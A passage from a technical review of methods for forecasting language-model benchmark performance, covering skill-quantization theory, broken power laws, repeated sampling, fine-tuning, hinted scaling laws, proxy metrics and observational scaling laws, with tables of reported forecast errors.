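A developer who knows the threshold can use a scaling law for loss to work out which combinations of parameters and tokens will reach it. But the threshold has to be measured on a model that has already crossed it. The team also did 28 smaller training runs, on up to 500 billion tokens each, and their scores on the four tests stayed so close to chance that they could not be used to identify 2.2 as the threshold. That value also does not apply to models with a different tokenizer or training text.

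The three large models began to score above chance at about the same loss, which suggests that luck mattered less here than in the seed experiments. This conclusion is tentative because there was only one run per size.

### Many small jumps behind a smooth loss curve

If models learn skills suddenly, something has to explain why their total loss falls so smoothly. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many small jumps. They assume that knowledge comes in separate skills, each either learned or not, and that models learn the most frequently useful ones first. They also assume that the frequency with which text calls on the k-th skill follows a power law, p_k ∝ k^(-(α+1)). A model that has learned the first n skills then has a loss of about

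L = a + constant × n^(-α)

where a is the loss that would remain if the model learned every skill. Most skills are so rarely useful that learning one barely moves the total. With α = 0.083, the exponent that the team measured for loss against model size in Pythia, learning ten times as many skills removes only about 17% of the reducible loss.

To derive scaling laws from skills, the team assumes that every skill uses the same number of parameters. The number of skills a model can learn is then proportional to its parameter count N, and the loss falls with exponent α as N grows. If every skill also needs the same minimum number of examples, the model needs more data to learn rarer skills, and the exponent for data is α/(α + 1).

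Some of the evidence comes from an artificial dataset of 500 subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks trained on it learned each subtask suddenly, while their total loss fell smoothly. Many sudden improvements can therefore add up to a smooth decline in loss, at least in data designed to fit that explanation.

Results on real text are less clear. In the Pythia models, the loss on some individual tokens dropped at one model size, but on most tokens it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues explain this by suggesting that most predictions draw on several skills. They may be right, but the explanation makes the theory hard to refute, because both gradual and sudden improvement fit it. They also grouped 10,000 tokens by the skill they seemed to require. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of -1.24, compared with a predicted -1.08, and they put the uncertainty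 at 0.2 or more. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a model learns is discrete.

The theory also predicts that the data exponent is always smaller than the parameter exponent, which is easy to check against published scaling laws.

| Scaling law | Exponent for parameters | Predicted exponent for data | Fitted exponent for data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
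| Chinchilla, original | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Chinchilla, refitted by Besiroglu's team | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The prediction is too low in all three cases, and data has the larger exponent in two of them. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) similarly reports that the theory usually underestimates how fast loss falls with training steps.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, tested the central idea on larger models. They did more than 110 training runs, using models with 290 million to 6 billion parameters and up to 300 billion training tokens, and tracked the loss on individual tokens of held-out text. For a typical token, most of the drop in loss happened in one short stretch of training. They fitted a sigmoid to each token's loss and took its midpoint as the time when the model learned the token. Many tokens were learned early, and progressively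 fewer were learned later. Using only these times and the average shape of a drop, they closely reproduced the rate at which the total loss fell.

This provides much better evidence than the artificial dataset does that the smooth curve depends on when models learn different things. It is weaker evidence for indivisible skills, because a token is not a skill and a sigmoid represents any falling curve as one main drop.

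In the examples Wang and colleagues show, the loss on the same token dropped at similar times in three runs with different seeds. Baherwani's team found that the timing varied a lot. The difference may come from model size, since Wang's three runs used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and Baherwani's largest had 410 million parameters. Wang's examples are also a small selection.

The theory implies that benchmark accuracy rises gradually if the test draws on skills of very different frequencies, and jumps if it depends on one skill or on several that are about equally common. Michaud and colleagues suggest that a forecaster could predict a new ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. If a skill helped with one token in a billion and took 1,000 examples to learn, a model would need about a trillion tokens to learn it. But the team's method for finding skills relies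 on tokens that a model already predicts confidently and correctly, so it can't estimate how often a skill would help if no model has learned it yet.

### The order in which models learn skills

The order in which tasks suddenly improve may be easier to predict than when each one does. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, on 91 simple tasks. Some tasks combined others, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then capitalising it. For each model, the team recorded when accuracy on each task first passed a fixed level.

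The models learned the skills at different times but in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81 between pairs of models. Copying came first, and multi-step arithmetic was among the last. The orders agreed when the team dated each skill by when a model reached a fixed level of accuracy, but not when they dated it by when the model reached a given fraction of its own best score.

The team also predicted how accuracy on combined tasks would change during training, without using any scores from those tasks. The squared correlation between predicted and actual curves averaged 0.68 to 0.84, depending on the model. However, the method used the curves of other tasks from the same run, along with the model's internal activity on prompts it had answered correctly. It can therefore estimate when a model learned a skill only after the model has learned it.

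### Power laws with breaks

Another approach is to fit a curve that has the jump built in. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, join several power laws into one smooth curve:

y = a + b·x^(-c₀) × ∏ [1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ)]^(-cᵢ·fᵢ)

Here y is the error or another score, and x is compute, model size or the amount of data. The constant a is the limit that y approaches, b sets the height of the curve, and c₀ is the slope of the first segment on logarithmic axes. The product has one factor for each break. In each factor, dᵢ is the position of the break, cᵢ is the change in slope, and fᵢ determines how gradual the change is. A curve with one break has six constants, and each further break adds three.

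The table shows an invented case in which the error starts at 100% and the curve breaks at 1,000 training examples (a = 0, b = 1, c₀ = 0, c₁ = 1).

| Training examples | Error, gradual break (f = 1) | Error, sharp break (f = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.9% | 100.0% |
| 500 | 66.7% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 93.3% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 50.0% |
| 10,000 | 9.1% | 10.0% |

A forecaster can detect the gradual break well before it happens. Halfway to the sharp break, the error has fallen by only a hundredth of a percentage point, which is too small a change for any ordinary benchmark to detect.

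Caballero and colleagues tested extrapolation past a sharp break using four-digit addition. They trained very small models on between 144 and 1,008 sums and averaged results from more than 1,000 seeds for each amount of data. The break came at around 415 sums, but the extrapolation was accurate only if the fit included data up to at least 720. Since the data ended at 1,008, the accurate forecast extended to at most 1.4 times the largest training set in the fit. Even with noiseless data generated from their own formula, they still needed points up to 415. Removing noise by repeating runs therefore can't reveal a sharp break much before it happens. They conclude that there is currently no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

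"Broken Neural Scaling Laws" claims that its curve, a broken power law, extrapolates better in general. In a comparison of five formulas on 20 language tasks, it was the most accurate on 15. One of the rival formulas includes the kind of sigmoid Finnveden used as a special case, so the comparison is relevant to his forecasts. But ten of the 20 tasks measured loss in language modelling or translation. The other ten were only five BIG-bench tasks, each tested with one and with two solved examples in the prompt, and the broken power law was best on seven of those ten.

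In 2023, one of the paper's authors told Finnveden that sigmoids do not extrapolate accurately and recommended the broken power law instead. Finnveden replied that his data points were much too noisy to extend a line through the last few. He thought it might be more practical to fit a power law only to scores above about 50%. He found it plausible that a forecast of how fast models approach the maximum score could ignore how fast they first rise above chance.

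Caballero's team fitted GPT-3's seven smaller models and accurately forecast the largest on several tests. On many others, the team reports, scores vary so much between seeds that a good forecast would need considerably more than seven points. Fitting a curve with six constants to seven points also leaves almost no data for checking the fit. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods return a single best estimate of the curve, so a forecaster can't tell from the result when very different curves fit equally well.

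### Whether emergence follows a law

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in 2024 that the emergence of new abilities follows no law. They wrote that scaling laws describe how well a model predicts text, while users care about new abilities, and that no known regularity gives confidence that these will keep appearing. They accepted that researchers could predict such abilities if they found a measure that changes smoothly, but thought one would be hard to find, especially for tasks that combine several skills.

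Nine models from different developers learned skills in a similar order, and on the addition task the chance of success rose fairly steadily with model size. These results are evidence against the idea that sudden improvements follow no pattern. They are a weaker answer to the practical point, because a forecaster can use either pattern only after seeing some models succeed. The addition experiment with noiseless data supports Narayanan and Kapoor more directly, since even perfect measurements did not reveal the break until the data reached it.

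Their larger doubt was whether scaling will keep producing new abilities, and experiments on skills that existing models have already learned can't answer that question. The researchers who found the threshold at a loss of 2.2 also caution that there may be no further thresholds for larger models to cross.

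## Forecasting tasks on which small models score near zero

Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the one before, have a 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1% chance of answering a typical question correctly. They are improving quickly, but on a 500-question test all three will score zero more than half the time. Those scores don't show the improvement, so a curve fitted to them can give almost any forecast for a larger model. *Hinted Scaling Laws* reports an extreme case on AIME, a mathematics contest for American high-school students. A sigmoid fitted to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models predicted almost 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%.

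The standard ladder fits mostly avoid this problem by leaving out runs or tests near chance. Researchers have tried four ways to get a signal from them instead: giving models many attempts, fine-tuning them on the task, showing them part of a solution, and measuring how well they predict an expert-written solution.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) use a method they call PassUntil, in which a model keeps answering a question until one or two of its answers pass. A model that first succeeds on its 40,000th attempt gets an estimated success rate of 0.0025%. They capped attempts at about 100,000 per question. An estimate from one or two passes is very rough, but the average over a whole test is steadier.

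They then fitted the success rate as e^(-c·N^(-α)), where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. OpenAI used the same form for coding problems, but with compute in place of parameters. The team trained two series of models, one on program code and one on code mixed with general text, and used models with 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters to forecast the success rate of one with 2.4 billion.

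| Task and series | Actual success rate | Forecast, one curve for the test | Forecast, one curve per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code series | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval, mixed series | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding, mixed series | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie, mixed series | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best-known result, the first forecast in the last column, was off by only 0.05% of the true value. The same method was off by 19% on Emoji Movie, in which the model has to name a film from a string of emojis. For questions that the small models almost never solved, the method used the loss on reference answers as well as sampling. The single curves relied only on sampling and missed by 9% to 21%. These errors are small in percentage points, but the target had only about 2.6 times the compute of the largest model in the fit.

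Repeated sampling did not make performance predictable on every task. Hu and colleagues also tested eight tasks in which the prompt shows four examples of an odd pattern for the model to continue. On three of them, the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts. On the other five, success rates grew increasingly faster than the formula predicted, so a forecast from the small models would have been too low.

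The team proved that, under its formula, tasks that need several reasoning steps would show the opposite pattern, because the hardest step increasingly limits performance on the whole task. The team suggests instead that a model has several internal ways of doing a task, and that a faster-improving one takes over as the model grows. A curve based on this idea fits the data better, but it has more constants, and the team did not use it to forecast a larger model's performance.

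*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* tests repeated sampling over a longer range, using Pythia models on 128 problems each from GSM8K and MATH. Its measure is pass-at-k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, 1,000 attempts give 63%. The team fitted

-log(pass-at-k) = E + A·C^(-α)

with separate constants for each k. On GSM8K, the floor E fell from about 2 with one attempt to almost zero with 100. Taken literally, a floor of 2 means that no amount of compute could raise single-attempt accuracy above about 14%. More attempts remove that implausible limit, but they also change the question, since a model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts is little use to someone who gets one answer.

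More attempts did not extend the range of the forecast either. The back-test described earlier needed models within about a hundredfold of the target's compute, or within about thirtyfold with 10,000 attempts. Even then, the typical error for the smaller numbers of attempts was about 10% of -log(pass-at-k), which for a true pass rate of 5% gives a forecast of 3.7% or 6.7%.

The team also tried a law that predicts pass rates from the probability a model gives to a reference solution. The law's constants stayed stable when the fit used only models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, but its forecasts were no more accurate overall. A forecaster would also have to predict the probability that the large model gives to the reference solution first.

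### Fine-tuning to bring the jump forward

Fine-tuning a small model on a task can lift it off the floor. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used this to estimate when an untuned model would start to succeed. They describe accuracy as a flat line followed by a straight rise:

accuracy = B + A·max(E - L, 0)

L is the model's pretraining loss, B is the floor score, A is the steepness of the rise, and E is the loss at which the rise begins. Fine-tuning on more examples moves E to a higher loss, which weaker models can reach. The team fits this shift as E(D) = k·(log D)^α + c, where D is the number of examples, and extrapolates to the few examples in a few-shot prompt. In a made-up example, the rise might begin at a loss of 2.2 after fine-tuning on 8,000 examples, 2.1 after 1,000 and 2.0 after 100. With five examples in a prompt and no fine-tuning,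 it would begin a little below 1.9.

Snell and colleagues fitted this law to checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model and checked it against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions. Using all the checkpoints, they predicted the loss at which the rise starts to within 0.1 of the true value on all four tests. They then removed the later checkpoints to see how early the forecast would have worked.

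| Test | Lead over the first model to succeed, in compute |
|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (grammatical or not) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

These leads are less impressive than they look because the team counted any forecast within 0.1 of the true loss as a success. By the Chinchilla formula, quadrupling the compute of a model trained with about 10^22 FLOP lowers its loss by only about 0.09. The allowed error is therefore about as large as the change in loss over the lead. On GSM8K, one forecast also failed narrowly, although the forecasts on either side of it succeeded.

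The method forecasts when accuracy will begin to rise, but not how high it will go. This can still be useful for comparing training data. The second version of OpenLLaMA, trained on different text, began to succeed at MMLU at a higher loss than the first, and the method predicted this order using only the 3-billion-parameter models.

The team also forecast accuracy on a harder test, the programming benchmark APPS, where even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 solved only 0.16% of problems. It estimated that accuracy would start to rise at about 325 billion parameters (range 250 to 500 billion). Nobody can check this, because Meta never released a Llama 2 of that size. The team does not know why fine-tuning shifts the point where accuracy starts to rise, and it cautions that training on one task may help less when a task combines many skills, as work by AI agents does.

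### Giving small models part of the solution

*Hinted Scaling Laws*, published in November 2026, makes the same benchmark easier by degrees. The hint level H is zero on the original test and rises as the model gets more help. The team tried three kinds of hint:

- Truncation puts the first part of a worked solution in the prompt. At H = 0.3, the model sees the first 30%.
- Masking puts the whole solution in the prompt but hides a random share of the words. At H = 0.3, it hides 70% of them.
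- Logit mixing lets a stronger model, the teacher, influence each token. Logits are the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities, and the method adds H times the teacher's logits to the small model's own.

The team removed the final answer from the worked solutions so that a model couldn't copy it. For mixing, they showed the teacher the reference solution and asked it to solve the problem another way.

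Accuracy rose smoothly with the hint level, even for models that scored near zero without help. The team could therefore fit one curve to compute and hints together:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A - L)·σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)) is the sigmoid function, and C is the base-10 logarithm of training compute. For released models, the team used the logarithm of the number of parameters instead. F is a floor for lucky answers, L and A are the lower and upper limits of the sigmoid, and the three β constants set its slope and position. To forecast a large model's performance without help, the team enters the model's compute and sets H to zero.

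An invented example with F = L = 0, A = 1, β₁ = 2, β₂ = 8 and β₃ = -47 shows why this works.

| Training compute (FLOP) | No hint | Half the solution | Whole solution, without the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.01% | 0.7% | 27% |
| 10^20 | 0.09% | 5% | 73% |
| 10^21 | 0.7% | 27% | 95% |
| 10^23 | 27% | 95% | 99.9% |

Giving a model half the solution raises accuracy here as much as using 100 times the compute, and giving it the whole solution raises accuracy as much as using 10,000 times the compute. A forecaster who has only the first three rows would learn very little from the scores without hints. But they could use the hinted scores to estimate how fast accuracy rises with compute and how much compute each hint is equivalent to, which is enough to work out the 27% at 10^23 FLOP. This forecast depends on the equivalence between hints and compute staying the same as the hint shrinks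 to nothing and the model grows.

Some ways of making a test easier don't help with forecasting. If the tester gives models the correct answers to 30% of the questions, every model that scored zero now scores 30%, and the results still don't distinguish a model that is close to succeeding from one that is far from it. The team tried this as a control, and the resulting forecasts were very poor.

### Results on the Delphi ladder

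The best test of hinting uses Delphi, a model ladder from Marin, a team that develops open language models (not the researcher Marín, who tested OPT and Pythia). The models all follow one recipe, on a mixture of web text, code and mathematics, according to *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the description published with one of them. Training compute ranges from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP. The largest model has 25 billion parameters. Marin registered a forecast of its final loss in advance, based on runs with a three-hundredth of the compute, and the forecast was accurate to within 0.2%.

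GSM8K accuracy was much harder to predict. Without hints, every Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scored between 0.5% and 2%, while the largest model scored 25.9%. Logit mixing, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the teacher, forecast that score to within 3 points from models with at most 10^20 FLOP, a thousandth of the target's compute. A standard sigmoid fitted to the same models without hints gave a prediction 13 points too low. Adding models up to 10^22 FLOP only reduced the shortfall to 12 points.

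The standard sigmoid can also overestimate the target's score, as it did when the team fitted it to only the three smallest models, which had at most 1/5,600 of the target's compute. When scores are this close to zero, a few lucky answers can determine whether the fitted curve is too flat or too steep.

The hinted forecasts stayed accurate when the team varied which models it fitted. Across nine choices of models, the average error was 3.3 points and the largest was 6.6 points, when the biggest model in the fit had 0.03% of the target's compute. But these results depended on training most of the models three times with different seeds and averaging their scores. With one run for each amount of compute, the average error rose to 10.2 points, so a developer would need repeated small runs as well as hints.

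A two-step forecast based on the penalty on the written GSM8K solutions did worse. When both steps used only small models, the forecast was almost a flat line at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points. The penalty kept improving, but the second step still had only near-zero scores to fit. Marin avoided this by fitting the second step to stronger models from other developers. A developer can't do this when it is training a model stronger than any it can test.

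### Other tests, and where hints fail

The team also tested both kinds of hint, truncation and masking, on released Qwen and Gemma models, using AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, which has very hard questions from many academic fields. It averaged the forecasts from the two. Across these tests and GSM8K, hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard sigmoid. In the Qwen2.5 case with the forecast of almost 100%, the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

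In the main comparison, the averaged forecast was more accurate than the standard one in 17 of 19 cases. These cases are not fully independent, because they repeat forecasts of the same five targets from different sets of smaller models. The standard sigmoid was also a weak baseline, because it has no floor and so fits lucky answers as the start of a rise in accuracy. Except for Delphi, developers may have trained the different sizes in a model family differently, so the families are not proper scaling ladders.

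Averaging the forecasts from the two hints hides some large errors. On Delphi, when the target model had more than ten times the compute of the fitted models, forecasts were far too low with masking alone and far too high with truncation alone. These errors largely cancelled, but they may not cancel on another test. Weak models also had trouble using the hints. Under truncation, no Delphi model below 10^22 FLOP scored above 12%, even when the prompt contained the whole solution except the answer.

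Logit mixing helps weak models more than strong ones, sometimes enough to reverse their order. On AIME, small Qwen2.5 models scored higher than large ones at intermediate hint levels, but the method needs scores to rise with model size. The small models had flatter logits, so the teacher's logits outweighed theirs more easily. When the two models disagreed at H = 1, the teacher's choice had the highest mixed logit 51% of the time with the smallest model and 37% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the logits mostly fixed the order and cut the forecast error from 6.4 to 4.8 points, but the team chose that correction after seeing the problem and tested it only on AIME.

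A teacher can also be hard to find. Ordinary mixing requires both models to share a tokenizer, so for most released families the teacher had to come from the same family. Some of these teachers wrote unnatural solutions that mentioned the hint, and the forecasts in those experiments were poor.

The team tried repeated sampling as a fourth kind of hint, counting each doubling of attempts as one more unit of help. This generally beat the standard sigmoid but did worse than averaging truncation and masking. Giving a weak model part of the solution seems to reveal more about it than giving it extra chances to succeed by luck.

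### Measuring how well a model follows an expert

A model that can't solve a problem may still predict the next step of someone else's solution. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, published in May 2026, uses this ability to forecast performance without having the model generate any text. The method runs the model once over a solution written by an expert, either a person or a stronger model, and records how well the model predicts each token.

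The team combines ten measures, such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top five choices, with eight ways of weighting the tokens, such as emphasising rare tokens or those where the model is uncertain. This gives 80 possible substitutes for accuracy, which the team calls proxy metrics. For each benchmark, it uses earlier checkpoints to select one that is easy to extrapolate.

It tested this on OLMo-3-7B by fitting accuracy up to 80,000 training steps and forecasting it at 1.4 million, about 18 times the compute. The average error over ten tests was 2.4 percentage points for the proxies, 5.9 for a curve based on ordinary loss, and 5.5 for a sigmoid in training steps. The table gives errors in percentage points and leaves out the two ARC tests, whose errors appeared earlier.

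| Test | Proxy | Loss | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.3 | 9.4 | 10.5 |
| MMLU | 0.1 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.4 | 2.3 | 12.9 |
| WinoGrande | 1.0 | 7.8 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 1.6 | 1.1 | 2.5 |
| PIQA | 2.9 | 2.5 | 6.8 |
| BoolQ | 3.7 | 11.1 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 6.9 | 8.6 | 0.0 |

The proxy had the smallest error on five of the ten tests. Its average error was lower mostly because it avoided misses of 8 points or more, which both other methods made. All ten tests are multiple-choice, and the forecasts cover one training run of one model, so they don't show that a proxy can forecast when accuracy on a hard written task will rise above zero.

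On six hard reasoning benchmarks, including AIME and a programming olympiad, the team extrapolated the proxies to about four times the compute with an average error of 3% of their range, but did not forecast accuracy. The team also used combinations of proxies to rank 18 models on reasoning tests left out of the selection. The average rank correlation with the models' true scores was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

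### Agents that cannot yet use their tools

Software agent tasks add another obstacle to forecasting. To fix a bug in a real program, a model has to issue many correctly formatted commands, which a model fresh from pretraining usually can't do. It will score near zero even with many attempts, whether or not it could have found the fix.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) get past the problem of near-zero scores by starting the model partway through another agent's successful attempt. They replay the attempt and run the program's tests after every code change to find the decisive step, which is the first change that makes the tests pass. The untrained model takes over just before that step and gets up to 16 tries to finish the repair.

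Yu and colleagues ranked ten base models on a 16-try test and compared that ranking with how their post-trained versions ranked on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. For HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, the correlation was -0.394, so the base models' scores on it did not predict how well the post-trained versions would do. The 16-try test was drawn from SWE-bench Verified itself, which may have raised its correlation, but a measure of how well the base models predicted the decisive step in attempts from a different benchmark also had a correlation of 0.964.

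These results help a developer choose which base model to post-train, but they don't forecast a larger model's score. Nobody has yet combined this kind of hint with a curve relating scores to compute. For agent benchmarks, *Hinted Scaling Laws* proposes replaying part of a successful attempt, but it tested only questions that a model answers in one turn.

### What each method requires

| Method | Requirements | Furthest successful test, as a multiple of compute |
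|---|---|---|
| PassUntil | Automatic checking; up to 100,000 attempts per question; almost no chance of guessing right | 2.6 |
| Fine-tuning | Training examples for the task; checkpoints to fine-tune | 4.3, for the start of the rise only |
| Truncation and masking | Correct worked solutions | Over 10 for the average of the two |
| Logit mixing | Correct solutions; a strong teacher with the same tokenizer; repeated small runs | 1,000, with a 3-point error |
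| Proxy metrics | Expert solutions; access to the model's token probabilities | 18, on multiple-choice tests |

Multiple-choice tests are unsuitable for PassUntil because a model that guesses among four options soon passes. Long agent tasks are a poor match because each attempt is expensive. *Hinted Scaling Laws* cites a cost of about $3,000 to $5,000 for one attempt by a frontier model at a cyberattack exercise run by Britain's AI Security Institute. At that price, 100,000 attempts would cost at least $300 million. Small models are cheaper to run, but not by enough to make so many attempts routine. Essays and open-ended research usually have no automatic way to count successes.

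Hints and proxies need far fewer attempts, but they require a known solution to each problem. GSM8K comes with written solutions. For AIME and Humanity's Last Exam, the hinting team had to generate solutions with frontier models and keep only the correct ones. It used 176 of the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, after removing questions with images, questions with multiple-choice answers, and questions for which it could not generate a correct solution. These forecasts therefore concern problems that some existing model can already solve. For an ability that no model has, people would have to write the solutions, which they could not do for an unsolved research problem.

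## Evidence from released models of many developers

The models that people use are often much larger than the ladder models, which were fairly small. Nearly all of them have also had post-training, the instruction tuning and reinforcement learning that developers add after next-token pretraining, while most ladder models had none. They come from dozens of developers who use different training text and methods, and forecasters can use their public scores without paying to train the models.

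But the forecaster has much less control. Many developers don't disclose their training compute, so Finnveden had to use an outside estimate to place GPT-4 on his curves. Two models with the same pretraining compute can score very differently because one had better post-training, and some models may have seen the test questions. Developers also choose which models to release and which scores to publish.

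### Observational scaling laws

Epoch AI's 2023 back-test compared models from different developers by their scaled compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared them by benchmark scores instead. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on eight common tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, GSM8K and HumanEval. They applied principal component analysis, which finds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation between models as possible. One weighted sum, close to an average of all the tests, accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Adding two more, which emphasise reasoning and programming, brought the total to about 97%.

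These three sums serve as capability scores, S, in a two-part law:

S = θ_f·log C + ν_f

log-odds of accuracy = β·S + α

C is training compute. The constants θ_f and ν_f differ between model families, while β and α depend only on the task. The law therefore assumes that families differ in how much capability they get from compute, but two models with the same capabilities do equally well on a task, whoever trained them.

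Within each model family, the main capability score rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute, but the slope differed a lot between families. Ten times the compute raised the score by 0.52 for Llama 2 and by 0.13 for OPT, so a single curve of accuracy against compute for all families fits badly.

Ruan and colleagues fitted the second part of the law to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2 model (8.4 × 10^22 FLOP) and tested it on the other 30. They also published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. The table gives root-mean-square errors on the held-out models, in points of normalised accuracy, for four tasks that Wei's team had listed as emergent.

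| Task | Predicted from compute | Predicted from capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| 3-digit subtraction | 25 | 11 |
| 2-digit multiplication | 35 | 10 |

For the two arithmetic tasks, the team cut the compute limit to a quarter because otherwise many of the models used for fitting would already have had nearly perfect scores. It also left GSM8K out of the capability scores, since including a test of school mathematics might have made arithmetic performance too easy to predict.

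With this many models, the jumps look like steep S-curves. According to the fitted curve, accuracy on three-digit subtraction rises from 10% to 90% over about a sixfold increase in compute, measured as the compute a Llama 2 model would need for the same capability. The two largest GPT-3 models differ in compute by more than that. For two-digit multiplication, the same rise takes almost a hundredfold increase.

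These predictions work only for models that have already been trained and tested, because each held-out model's capability scores come from its own results on other benchmarks, as in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method. Forecasting an untrained model's accuracy also requires the first part of the law, with constants measured on smaller models of the same family. The compute column is an easy baseline to beat because it ignores differences between families.

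The method works for models whose developers disclose nothing about compute, which makes it useful for agents, models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Ruan's team fitted the scores of weaker chat models on two collections of agent tasks and predicted the scores of the strongest models. The error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench, where GPT-4 and Claude 2 were held out, and 6 points on AgentBoard, where only GPT-4 was held out. With one or two held-out models per collection, the smaller error could easily be luck.

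HumanEval had the largest weight in both agent predictions. Yu's team later found that base models' HumanEval scores did not predict how well their post-trained versions repaired software. The two results are compatible because Ruan's models were already post-trained and ranged from very weak to GPT-4, and a test can separate weak models from strong ones without helping to rank ten similar ones.

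Ruan's team also predicted how much prompts that show worked reasoning would help larger models. They fitted one curve to GSM8K scores from these prompts and another to scores from ordinary few-shot prompts. The table gives values calculated from the two published curves.

| Equivalent Llama 2 compute (FLOP) | Ordinary prompt | Prompt with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 2% | 3% |
| 10^23 | 7% | 19% |
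| 10^24 | 18% | 64% |

The two curves were fitted only to the weaker models, but they predicted the stronger models' scores fairly well under both kinds of prompt. In a test on the smallest models, written reasoning would seem almost useless.

It is less clear what the capability scores measure. In the master's thesis *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the main score is largely a stand-in for model size and that the method overfits the benchmarks used to build it. A statistical model that separated size from capability and allowed for measurement error in each benchmark predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately. A stand-in for size can still be good enough for forecasting, but the overfitting is a bigger problem because forecasters usually want to predict scores on benchmarks outside the original eight.

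### The best score for a given amount of compute

Most of the curves so far describe a typical model. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) instead asked what a developer with a given pretraining budget could achieve with good post-training. They used about 5,000 existing sets of results, mostly from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models with downloadable weights, and tested another 2,400 models themselves.

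For each benchmark, they fitted a sigmoid to the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute:

boundary = y₀ + L·σ(a + b·log₁₀ C)

Here y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. All models fine-tuned from the same base model count as having the same compute, C.

This fit uses pinball loss, which assigns a penalty of 0.98 to a model that scores one point above the curve and only 0.02 to a model that scores one point below. The total penalty is lowest when about 2% of the models lie above the curve, whereas an ordinary fit would run through the middle of the points.

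The team preferred this to fitting the highest score, because the highest score tends to rise just because more people submit models, and it can come from a single suspicious model. One fine-tuned version of the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, with "Benchmaxx" in its name, scored 83% on BIG-Bench Hard and 48% on competition mathematics. The next best versions of the same base model scored 36% and 8%. The team did not investigate the cause, but leaked questions or training aimed at those tests would explain it.

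To test whether the boundary holds over time, Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard models into four periods. The first ended in June 2024, and each of the others lasted three months. They fitted the boundary on one period and measured the share of models from the next period that fell below it. If the boundary had not moved, the share would be 98%. The measured share stayed within 2 percentage points of that on BIG-Bench Hard, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR.

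This describes the share of models under the curve, and the predicted scores can be wrong by much more than 2 points. A horizontal line at 100% accuracy would pass the same test, because every model falls on or below it, which makes the share only 2 points too high. Pinball loss does penalise a boundary that is far too high, and it was also stable on these four tests. Averaged over all six tests, a constant boundary that ignored compute missed the intended share by 3.6 points, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid. The sigmoid's pinball loss on later models was about a fifth lower. Compute therefore helps to predict the best attainable score, but only moderately by this measure.

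The team also compared the periods only over the range of compute that both covered, so the result shows that the boundary changed little over time at levels of compute developers had already used. It doesn't show whether the curve could be extended to a model with ten times as much compute, which is what Krajewski and Bhagia tested with their ladders.

The table gives the boundary at 10^24 FLOP, fitted to all periods together, along with how it changed and how much post-training added to the base models' scores.

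| Test | Boundary at 10^24 FLOP | Change over time | Gain from post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH Level 5 (hardest competition problems) | 53.9% | Rose | Large |
| IFEval (following explicit instructions) | 82.8% | Rose somewhat | Large |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 70.0% | Stable | Small |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 56.3% | Stable | Small |
| MuSR (reasoning about long stories) | 53.5% | Stable | Small |
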